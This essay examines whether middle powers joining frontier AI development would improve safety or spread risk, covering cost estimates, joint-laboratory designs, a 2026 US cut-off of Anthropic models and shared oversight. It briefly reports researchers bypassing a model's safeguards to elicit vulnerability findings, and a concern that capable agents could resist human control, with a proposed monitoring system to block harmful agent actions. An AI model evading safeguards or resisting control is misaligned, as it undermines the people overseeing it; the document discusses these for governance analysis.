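# Middle powers in frontier AI development: whether wider participation improves safety or spreads risk

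## Who the middle powers are and how they could take part

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Governments and researchers elsewhere have proposed that middle powers, a loose group that includes Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, should help build them too, alone or together. Supporters expect this to let more governments inspect and restrain a risky technology. Critics expect it to add competitors to a race that is already too fast and create more places from which dangerous capability can leak. Part of the disagreement arises because people have different countries in mind and may use "taking part" to mean anything from owning a laboratory to testing another country's product.

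### Which countries count

International-relations scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is, and the disagreement has carried over into writing on AI. In their memo *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "AI bridge powers". They mean countries that could contribute to a shared model because they have their own researchers, data and computing infrastructure, but could not sustain frontier development alone.

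*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines a middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of frontier models, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making still affects how companies deploy them. It identifies frontier developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and takes its threshold of 10^26 operations from a California statute. By outside estimates, neither Mistral AI in France nor Cohere in Canada had trained a model with that much compute as of 30 July 2026, so both countries stay on the list. A single training run above the threshold would take France off it. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria are included because of the rules they are writing, though they would probably struggle to meet the blueprint's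 test.

Other lists are shorter. ECFR's *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) deals mostly with Europe, Japan and South Korea. Each list suits its purpose, since a paper on regulation will select for regulatory power and a proposal for a laboratory will select for chips. The sensible definition for deciding who could help build a frontier model is close to the blueprint's: a state or bloc with substantial AI resources and diplomatic weight that does not host the leading developers. The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American and the US government has the most power over that company.

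### What a frontier model takes, and who has it

A developer trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network and repeatedly adjusting the network's numbers, called weights, until it predicts well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it. Training takes data, thousands of specialised chips, a data centre with enough electricity to run them, and people who know how to keep the process from failing.

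The middle powers are weakest in chips. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, according to Abecassis and colleagues, who use data from the research organisation Epoch AI. For October 2025, they count the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 processors in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together, about a fourteenth of the American figure. The count includes only clusters that Epoch has identified, so the totals are surely too low, and the shares may be wrong where owners don't disclose their capacity. But ECFR's estimate for early 2026 is similar, with the United States and China holding around 90 per cent of supercomputing capacity.

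Later spending figures show no sign that the gap is closing. Brookings reports that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. On 30 July 2026, the EU opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. It is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes private investors will add €20 billion.

The shares also don't show who owns the data centres. A data centre in Frankfurt may belong to an American company, and its advanced chips almost certainly come from an American designer. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that sufficient computing power means, in practice, American GPUs (the processors on which developers train AI). A country can therefore acquire more chips and remain just as exposed to American export rules.

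Their case for pooling is that the cost of running a model grows with use, while the cost of training one is the same however many users a country has. A small country therefore pays little to run a model, but a state of ten million people that wants to train its own frontier model faces the same bill as a state of three hundred million. The blueprint projects that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, which several states could split.

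The middle powers look much stronger on staff, at least by the blueprint's measure. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. That count would include a Canadian who has spent fifteen years at a company in San Francisco, and it doesn't show whether she would go home. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment write that the United States and China command a large share of the top researchers, which is more relevant to anybody hiring next year. Data is a lesser obstacle. Most of what developers train on is public, and a group of states could jointly buy the expensive remainder, which paid experts have written or labelled.

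The countries with the most resources also release the most models. By ECFR's count, the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, and the rest of the world released 13. South Korea has since done better than its resources would predict. Its science ministry counts eight Korean models on Epoch's "notable" list for 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese models. Brookings, which reports these figures, adds that the Korean models are not on a par with the best.

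### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Advocates of wider participation often say they want to democratise AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of this. It can mean that more people use AI systems, help to develop them, share in the profits and other benefits, or have a say in governance, meaning decisions about how AI is used and developed and who gains from it.

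The four kinds of democratisation can occur separately, and they can conflict. A company that publishes a model's weights widens both use and development, but people outside the company may have no say in the decision, and nobody can reverse it afterwards. A public vote to restrict access to a model would widen governance and narrow use. Seger and her co-authors warned against treating access as the whole of democratisation, and gave governance the leading role because somebody has to settle the trade-offs among the other three.

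If the scheme is applied to states, a seat on a laboratory's board would give the Canadian government a say, but whether Canadians also get one depends on what their parliament can find out and do. The blueprint's thesis lists sovereignty, democratic values, competitiveness, innovation and national security as reasons to build. Safety appears later, as a strategic goal and a way to attract talent.

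### Five forms of participation

A joint laboratory is an organisation that several states own or fund and that trains advanced models for its members. The blueprint's precedents include Airbus and CERN, the European particle-physics centre. Abecassis and colleagues leave open who would hold the weights. The founding members could license the model, run it centrally and give members access, publish it, or combine these approaches. Central operation would leave very few copies to guard, while licensing could put a copy in every member country. Members could block a training run or a release under their agreed voting rule, and the state hosting the computers could shut them down. The United States would also have influence from outside. Brookings expects it to react even to a carefully framed effort, and mentions licence conditions on chips and tighter terms in cloud contracts.

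A national developer is a company or institute that one middle power backs as its own model builder. France has Mistral, South Korea supports competing consortia, and Japan has selected Noetra, a venture with 44 corporate and institutional investors, to build models for robotics and industry. The developer holds the weights, so its owners and home government can veto how the model is used. But they are less independent than the word "national" implies. Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules, and Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as financier and customer. A developer also gives up its own veto if it releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download.

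A middle power could instead become a junior partner in a US-led project, contributing money, electricity, equipment or staff in return for access and perhaps some say in decisions. The closest arrangement so far is Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for minerals, semiconductors, computing and models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and, since late June 2026, the EU. In such a project, the American company or agency in charge would presumably keep the weights, and the US government could veto nearly anything. The junior partners' only leverage would be to withhold what they supply, which is not trivial because American chip production depends on European lithography machines and Asian memory.

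Membership of Pax Silica might also rule out the other options. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters obtained in August, telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" at odds with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but read literally, it could also cover a joint laboratory of American allies.

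Privileged access means that a government or its chosen institutions can use a model before the public does, or use one that the public never gets. The developer keeps the weights and can refuse access, and its government can block access even if the developer agrees to it. ECFR describes this route as a special, dependent relationship. By contrast, a user who downloads an open-weight model has the weights and needs nobody's continued permission, but had no part in deciding how the developer made the model.

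The fifth form is testing or regulating models without building them. An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced models and reports what it finds to the developer and its own ministers. The UK's institute, UK AISI, was the first. A regulator sets conditions for sale in its market. Neither needs to hold the model's weights. A regulator with statutory powers can block a sale at home, but not a training run abroad. A tester usually can't block either. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their own results.

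### The cut-off of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the danger of depending on American models was mostly hypothetical. The case that changed this began when Anthropic, an American developer, widened access to its Mythos Preview model. Since April, it had offered the model through a programme called Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that were hunting for flaws in important software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The post named no countries, but Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* gives a list that includes Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The list came from an unnamed Financial Times source and reached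 Glenbrook through TechCrunch.

A week later Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards (trained refusals and filters that block dangerous requests), was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

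The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the government's own testers later judged the safeguards very strong. Anthropic had a strong interest in presenting the matter this way, and the government has published no comparable account of its reasons.

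The cut-off lasted 18 days, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls took effect on 12 June and ended on 30 June, and users had Fable 5 back on 1 July. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 earlier, after the government gave its approval on 26 June. Fortune (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary's letter as allowing release to "certain trusted partners". The two weeks in the headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, is right only for those organisations. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, writes of about three weeks.

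Foreign institutions that wanted Mythos 5 waited much longer. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had an offer of access before the order but was still negotiating the security terms. The order halted those negotiations for the time being. According to Techzine, some Glasswing members kept using the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention. Several retellings are therefore not quite accurate in saying that Washington took away exactly what the partner countries had just received.

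European officials then took their case to the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) rightly emphasizes this step, because the company had been willing to give access but needed the US government's permission. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, but it did not get Mythos 5.1, which already existed by then. The British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to one unnamed person cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), although it had been among the first outside the United States to test the original.

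Within days of the order, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported a rush towards "sovereign AI", meaning models under a country's own control. The law professor Théodore Christakis thinks that Europeans misread the episode, and that nobody in Washington meant it as a "kill switch" against allies. He is probably right about the motive, since the trigger was a technical finding and American customers lost service too. But the order restricted access by nationality, and a government planning its hospitals or electricity grid around a foreign model has to consider Washington's power to cut off access as well as its motive. Washington also pressed OpenAI, the other leading American developer, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners for a time.

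### The two claims

The cut-off strengthened the argument that middle powers need some AI capability of their own, but it did not show that the world would be safer if they had it. Two claims about safety still need to be tested.

One argument for wider participation is that it widens oversight, meaning the power to inspect development, demand changes and stop a training run or a release, because more governments taking part means more people who can object. The argument holds that this also adds legitimacy, which depends on whether the people affected by a decision have good reason to accept the authority of those who made it. ECFR favours a club of middle powers but gives a reason to doubt that it would widen oversight. It says most middle powers currently care more about innovation than about regulation, and it advises them to start with development and leave governance for later.

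The other claim is that participation spreads dangerous capability. Each new developer needs model weights, staff who know the methods, and secure facilities, and a spy or a careless employee can compromise any of these. States that share a model may also disagree about who else should have it.

Joint control of a laboratory can be both a benefit and a danger for the same reason. Abecassis and colleagues count it as a benefit that several states with different interests will find it hard to withhold a model they control together from everyone else. That is reassuring for a country that has just lost access to a tool for defending its hospitals. But if the model can also help someone attack a hospital, the difficulty of withholding it is the danger that critics have in mind.

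## Joint laboratories: designs, costs and the chance of reaching the frontier

The closer a joint laboratory gets to the frontier, the more it could improve safety or spread risk. However carefully its members drafted the treaty, a laboratory whose best model was two years behind would have little effect either way, because an attacker could probably find a better model elsewhere and the leading companies would have little reason to change their plans when the members objected. Most of the designs are for a laboratory near the frontier, but the money that governments have committed so far would cover a very small part of the cost.

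### The Oxford-led blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues would concentrate the research at a few core sites, fewer than the number of member states, because good researchers need enough other good researchers around them. They point to Meta, which has struggled to reach the frontier despite having abundant chips and data, partly, they think, because it lacks leading researchers. The computing could be more spread out, since data centres in several countries can share pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Abecassis and colleagues concede, though, that chips in one place still perform somewhat better. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licences in proportion, an arrangement partly modelled on CERN.

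The pooled data would come partly from the member states' collections and partly from companies that share theirs in return for preferential access. The research programme would combine many small, speculative projects with a few very large training runs. The authors hope better methods will let the partnership keep up on less money, and they cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France as developers that came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

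For hardware, the plan relies on machines that European governments have already bought or promised. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs, and under the memo's timetable five EU gigafactories would each supply more than 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. That timetable now looks doubtful because the tender opened only at the end of July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026), which leaves at most seventeen months to choose the sites, build the facilities and install the chips.

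The cost projections are simple extrapolations. The projection for a leading training run starts from an estimated $480 million for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI. That figure includes hardware and electricity but not salaries. Multiplying it by 2.4 for each later year, the annual growth rate from 2016 to 2024, gives $6.6 billion for 2028. The projection for a leading computing cluster starts from the $3 billion of hardware used for Grok 3 and multiplies it by 1.9 a year, which gives $20.6 billion for 2028.

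Small changes in the assumed growth rate of training costs have large effects over three years. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, says the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, the 2028 training run would cost about $20.6 billion, coincidentally the same as the blueprint's figure for a whole cluster. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, against their own estimate of $1.15 billion. They also repeat a warning from Epoch AI that the method has significant limitations.

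The costs these figures omit matter more than the growth rate. According to the memo's notes, the figures are prices for one run and one cluster, and a leading laboratory may undertake several such projects a year. A government that budgeted $6.6 billion could pay for a single successful run, but not for the experiments, failed attempts and salaries behind it, and it would have to pay again for the next generation.

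### What a full attempt might cost

In *The Moonshot*, an essay published within days of the June cut-off, Anton Leicht (2026) estimates that the whole undertaking would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half of that, $275 billion to $300 billion, would buy about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips and the data centres to house them, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts of power.

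Staff would cost another $65 billion, because the project would have to match American pay in cash and compensate recruits for the shares they gave up. Leicht allows $25 billion for buying out roughly half of the middle powers' existing AI companies, $25 billion for commandeering or renting computers until the new ones are ready, $13 billion for energy and grid work, and $3 billion for American coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision). The last item is $80 billion to keep voters' support, for instance through electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres. Leicht describes this as, in effect, a package of bribes. The items total between $486 billion and $511 billion.

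Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and may be off by a lot, but he trusts the order of magnitude. His chip count is a guess at what one major American developer has already scheduled, adjusted for the project's smaller customer base and heavier research needs. The political payments are the least certain item, but the total would still be around $400 billion without them or the company buyouts. The 3 million Blackwell chips would be 38 times the number of H100 equivalents that the blueprint counted in the six G7 countries outside the United States, and each Blackwell chip is faster than an H100, so the gap in computing power would be larger still.

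The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Abecassis and colleagues price one cluster like those a leading developer might own in 2028, while Leicht prices everything such a developer would use over four years, including the chips that run its own coding agents. Leicht's figure is the relevant one for judging whether middle powers could reach the frontier and stay there. The blueprint also accepts that staying competitive requires continuous research.

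In his version, a small group of founders would run the laboratory as a company with about 3,000 technical staff. Each government would appoint a senior official as "project czar" to deal with the laboratory but stay out of technical work. He expects hard bargaining over location and would spread the organisation across several cities, which partly conflicts with the blueprint's proposal for a few concentrated sites. If all went well, the laboratory might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch.

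Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. He writes that some readers will take the essay as a plan and others as a *reductio ad absurdum*, and near the end he says that no real cabinet will agree to the sum. The $500 billion figure therefore partly serves to show how unlikely the project is, which gives him some reason to make it look daunting. But he also compares it to the special debt packages that Germany has taken on alone.

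### Airbus, CERN and training without a centre

Airbus appears in many of these proposals because several European countries combined their aircraft makers, with state support, and eventually matched Boeing. The Public AI Network's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) applied the idea to AI models and compared the ways a country can obtain frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues adapted that comparison and added a multinational partnership, which they rate above buying closed models, adopting open ones or backing a national champion. Leicht uses Airbus as a model for ownership, in which the public would carry the early risk, own the resulting company and later sell part of it. Any member that left early would lose its stake, which would give members a reason to stay.

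The comparison is weakest on speed. Airbus took decades to catch up, but successful aircraft designs also sell for decades. Leicht thinks that reaching the frontier with one model "helps for about three months", after which the laboratory needs customers and revenue to pay for the next one. The blueprint acknowledges in a note that Airbus, CERN and the other precedents would need significant adaptation to move fast enough.

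CFG has proposed a "CERN for AI" with one hub for researchers, one to five hubs for machines, and €35 billion for computing over three years. That budget lies between the blueprint's price for a single cluster and Leicht's for a whole developer. SPRIND, the German government's innovation agency, has instead chosen a competition whose stated vision is three frontier laboratories for Europe. Having three teams protects against backing the wrong leaders, but it divides the chips and researchers that the other designs would combine.

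The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, proposes to train a shared model without a central data centre. In AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed weights to a central point, where software merges the copies and returns an improved model. The training data never leaves the site, and every partner may build its own version from the result. At the project's planning workshop in Paris, its chief science advisor, Yann LeCun, argued that no single laboratory can or should train the world's foundation models alone, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. Single companies plainly can train such models, though whether they should is open to argument.

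Tapestry has published its first results, including disappointing ones. In tests that ended on 1 September 2026, organisations in India, Australia and the United States trained models together across four sites. With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of times the sites merged their updates made the result about a third worse, so the sites can't reduce communication much by training separately for longer. The Indian site had better hardware than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. A coalition of middle powers would have the same problem on a larger scale, since its members own very different amounts of computing power. More encouragingly, when one site dropped out, the others kept training.

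The project also tried to give models a local character by training them on culturally specific material. This training changed how the models answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change their behaviour in open-ended use. This is an early result from a small project, but it is relevant to governments that want a "sovereign" model in order to embed national values.

The AI Alliance planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale model no earlier than the summer of 2027, if it could find the computing, data and capital. Its working groups also expect to start from an existing open-weight model. The partners so far are mostly universities, non-profits and young companies, and none could contribute anything close to the sums in Leicht's budget. Tapestry is better evidence about how to share training than about whether a coalition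 could reach the frontier.

### What governments have agreed to

The nearest thing to a joint laboratory that middle powers have agreed on is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support. The founding statement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes pooling public computing and private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it the European Future AI Lab and gives the second quarter of 2027 as its expected start.

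Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The Élysée values the cash and in-kind resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, have promised €800 million over five years in funding, computing time and engineering help. The seven states are studying whether to add 100 million hours of GPU time a year, also for five years. They would hold these resources through a public consortium, which would own a non-profit company that hires the researchers and picks the projects.

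A hundred million processor-hours equals about 11,400 processors running day and night for a year, less than half of what Jupiter has. If they were H100s, which can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and achieved 40 per cent of that speed in practice, a training run that used all those hours would reach about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. That is barely above the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to identify a frontier developer, and it would leave nothing for any other experiment that year. EFAI's first phase is worth roughly one month of the rent that, according to Leicht, Anthropic pays xAI for one cluster, which is $1.25 billion a month.

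EFAI may not be trying to match the leading developers' large language models. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that it will work on technologies beyond today's large language models, including new learning methods and tools for scientific discovery. It also plans to study world models, which predict how a physical scene will change after an action. These are reasonable subjects for a laboratory that can't outspend its competitors, but they make EFAI an unlikely source of an alternative to Anthropic's models in the next few years.

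Libnanews reports no safety conditions in the launch statement, such as tests before a release or rules for guarding the weights. The founders may still have some in mind, since they haven't yet appointed the management or set up either legal body. They advertise open science but haven't decided how to license the models and weights, which may be the laboratory's most important remaining safety decision.

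EFAI also appears to be late. France, Germany and the Commission announced a non-profit "European Frontier AI initiative" in November 2025. It was due to launch in late March 2026, according to *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists world models among the initiative's early priorities. If this is the same project under an earlier name, as seems likely, it will start work about a year after its planned launch. CFG had praised the original timetable because each year of waiting makes a frontier attempt more expensive.

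Most of any extra money would have to come from the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are now negotiating. In November 2026, 59 European founders and scientists wrote a letter asking for a dedicated AI allocation, without naming a figure, and complaining of "featherweight budgets", according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). They warned that anything the negotiators leave out won't exist before 2035.

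Companies have also pooled resources without a treaty. Cohere, Canada's leading developer, has merged with Aleph Alpha, a German one, and the larger company can share engineers and customers. But Leicht, who already refers to the two as one firm, thinks neither it nor Mistral has come close to parity. He would move their staff into the new project and discard the corporate structures, because he believes top researchers see these companies as failures. That judgement is harsh on businesses that never had a frontier budget, but it is probably accurate about recruitment. Merging two companies in the same position does little to change that.

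Canada and Germany have also committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the blueprint. LawZero is working on "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own, rather than trying to match the leading models. Most developers are building agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions in a row, and Bengio thinks a sufficiently capable agent could come to resist human control. One part of Scientist AI would propose explanations for the data it has seen and judge how probable each one is. Another would answer questions by weighing those explanations, and would express uncertainty where they conflict.

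Such a system could help researchers and also supervise somebody else's agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if the estimate exceeded a set limit. It would have to understand the agent's plans well enough to predict their consequences, so its knowledge can't be far behind the agent's, even if it never acts. Users could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which step would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. Researchers need to show that a trained system can catch a strong agent's harmful plans when ordinary filters miss them.

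Leicht counts LawZero among the long shots. He argues that if a better approach exists, a company with far more chips will probably find it first. This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to overtake the leaders with a clever idea, but it is weaker against LawZero, which would achieve much of what it wants if an American company adopted a working Scientist AI.

| Estimate or commitment | Sum | What it covers |
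|---|---|---|
| Leicht's project | about $500 billion over four years | a complete frontier developer |
| CFG's "CERN for AI" | €35 billion over three years | competitive computing |
| Abecassis and colleagues, cluster | $20.6 billion | one leading cluster in 2028 |
| Abecassis and colleagues, training run | $6.6 billion | one leading run in 2028 |
| EFAI (launched) | over €1 billion, partly in kind | first phase of a research laboratory |
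| LawZero (committed) | up to C$300 million | research on a non-agentic system |

Governments have so far promised less than a third of the projected cost of a single training run in 2028. The figures are in different currencies, but the gap is too large for exchange rates to matter.

### American chips and American pressure

Both the blueprint and Leicht's project depend on chips from the United States, so money would not be enough if the US government blocked their sale. Leicht thinks a government willing to restrict exports of models would be unlikely to allow unrestricted chip sales to a foreign project that aims to reproduce those models. The US government already has the legal authority to block the sales, other buyers would take the chips, and nearly the whole supply passes through one American company.

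The project would have some protection at first, because Nvidia wants more customers and has influence in Washington, and because many American officials would not believe the project could succeed. Their disbelief would protect it less as the laboratory improved. American intelligence agencies might well ignore a weak European model, then press for a halt to chip exports once it became strong.

Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". The members would agree in advance that if Washington cut off their chip supply, they would stop supplying what American chip production needs. That includes raw materials and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. If Japan and South Korea joined, it would also include memory chips. The plan would threaten Nvidia as well as the US government, and Leicht expects the company to lobby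 for the easiest solution, which is to keep selling to everyone.

The mechanism is plausible, but Leicht admits it is very risky. It would use up leverage that the same countries could otherwise use to secure access to American models. It also depends on a coalition that may not exist. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. The coalition he considers realistic, made up of the EU, Canada and Australia, leaves out the main makers of memory chips. Timing also favours Washington, because lithography machines already in factories would keep working for some time after an embargo, while a halt in chip deliveries would disrupt a project waiting for them almost at once. The United States could also retaliate over trade or defence, where most of these countries have more to lose.

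European governments are slowly trying to reduce this dependence. At the Paris summit where EFAI began, Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity, and BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML promised large chip design centres, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. These chips are for cars, aircraft and robots. None of this replaces the processors that developers use to train frontier models, and EFAI's founding partners include an American maker of such processors.

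Washington might not need an embargo, because it could persuade members to leave one at a time. Leicht imagines it offering a close ally large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls in return for leaving, and he thinks Britain is the most likely to get such an offer. A member that accepts gets the benefits at once, while the others are left with a weaker project and a larger share of the bill, which gives each of them more reason to leave. The draft State Department letter on Pax Silica suggests that American officials have at least considered making allies choose.

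The obvious remedy, which Leicht recommends, is for members to irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start. He recognises that this is politically difficult. Governments would have to make their largest commitment when they know least about whether the project will work, and that commitment would have to survive elections. He expects at least two years of visible costs without visible benefits, during which the technology may also be growing less popular.

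### Securing access instead

For now, Leicht prefers a much cheaper policy. Middle powers would negotiate access to American models, attract American investment, and make themselves useful enough to the American industry that cutting them off would hurt it. They would spend their own money on using AI well. The research organisation Forethought also advises them to secure access to models rather than build their own.

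Supporters of a joint laboratory reply that an access agreement is useful only while Washington is willing to honour it, and they can now cite the June cut-off. At the Paris summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year, HotNews.ro reported. The blueprint adds that a dependent country may face worse prices and the risk that a foreign provider copies its data. These are fair objections to relying on access alone, but a joint laboratory would itself depend on Washington for chips, and perhaps for coding agents, for years before it produced a replacement for an American model. During those years, its members would still have to seek good terms for access to American models while building a rival to them.

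### Whether near the frontier is near enough

The strongest reply to the cost estimates is that a partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence", as Abecassis and colleagues write. A good model somewhat behind the frontier would still help members' economies and armed forces and strengthen their negotiating position. Even a failed attempt would leave them with trained staff, datasets and computing infrastructure. Members would benefit from having started if AI progress continues, and would lose little if it stalls.

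Leicht answers that being a "fast follower", a developer that stays a steady few months behind the leaders, is a poor strategy whether or not the United States withholds its best models. If it does, the follower can no longer study or imitate them, and its own model won't be good enough for the purposes that made the frontier so important. If it doesn't, buying access is cheaper than building a model. He also doubts that the gap would stay steady. Developers increasingly use their own coding agents for research, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones. A follower limited to weaker agents would fall further behind with each generation.

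The blueprint partly agrees with him. Its own memo argues against fast-following, on the grounds that it needs constant subsidy and leaves the whole economy using inferior tools. The memo also says that only "frontier-competitive capabilities" would free members from the choice between dependence and weakness. So the claim that the partnership needn't dominate seems to mean that it could be a close second or third, which would still require most of Leicht's budget. A laboratory that fell short would still produce useful datasets and trained staff, but nobody gives those as the reason for building it.

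Leicht's dilemma leaves out the case that has actually occurred, in which access was generally available and then stopped for 18 days. A country with an adequate model of its own could have kept its hospitals and ministries running on it until access to the American one was restored, even if its own model was about six months behind. Such a backup has some value even if the frontier stays mostly open. It would also cost far less than $500 billion, since a national developer or a downloaded open-weight model can supply much of what is needed. However, a backup model would not give its owners much say over what the leading companies train next.

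## How shared control could widen oversight and legitimacy

Governments that own a laboratory together could decide what it trains and releases, which no customer of an American company can do. For this to make anyone safer, the owners must be able to use their board seats to find out what the laboratory is planning, judge whether it is dangerous, agree on a response, and shut down the computers if necessary. If they fail at any of these, the laboratory will operate much as it would under a single owner.

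No multinational frontier laboratory has ever operated, so all the evidence on how shared control would affect oversight and legitimacy is indirect. The best evidence is the voting rules of older international organisations, which at least show what governments have been willing to agree to.

### Finding out what the laboratory is doing

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a US-led partnership in which allied governments and the leading AI companies would build frontier models together. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, thinks joint ownership would force some openness, because the partners would have to know when a training run was going to start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which datasets it would use. One government acting alone can hide all of this. During the Second World War, the US government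 hid much of the atomic bomb's funding from the vice president, the cabinet and Congress.

From those details, members would learn how big a run was, but little about what the model could do. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so members voting before the run would have to rely on a forecast. Belfield suggests testing before, during and after the partnership's first run. Tests during the run would be the most useful to a member considering stopping it, because they would measure the model itself before training had finished.

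The members' own security rules could still keep information from them. Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network, gave its members free access to inventions and technical data. But American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about military satellites, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). An AI model that can break into computer networks is more like a military satellite than one that carries telephone calls. Belfield would put the partnership's computers in the United States, protected by American security agencies, and he notes that many government facilities admit only citizens. Under such rules, a Dutch or Canadian official might see only a summary edited by the Americans.

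A joint laboratory might also help researchers study other developers' models. Chatham House suggests that a "CERN for AI" could arrange access to closed systems, so that researchers could compare their safety, biases and robustness. This access could be valuable even if the laboratory's own model was mediocre. But governments can send testers to the leading companies without building a laboratory, so access is a weak reason to fund one.

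### Judging the danger

Members need experts who understand the evidence and don't work for the laboratory. There aren't many, and the laboratory will want to hire the same people. A small country that sends its best researchers to build the model may have nobody left at home who can check it.

CERN deals with this partly through its *Council rules of procedure*, under which the Director-General and the chairs of the scientific policy, finance and audit committees attend Council meetings, so the states' delegates can question them before voting. That should work well for deciding whether an accelerator is worth its price, but it would work less well for a training run if the careers of the people answering the questions depended on it.

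Leicht would give each of his national "project czars" a team of specialists, similar to the British taskforce that became UK AISI. The teams would provide independent expertise, but he wants the czars to be convinced from the start that the project is viable. They would warn the laboratory when it was about to cross a government's firm limits, and warn governments when they were close to obstructing the laboratory. This would make the czars well suited to holding a coalition together, but poorly suited to judging whether to halt a $500 billion project, which they may have to recommend.

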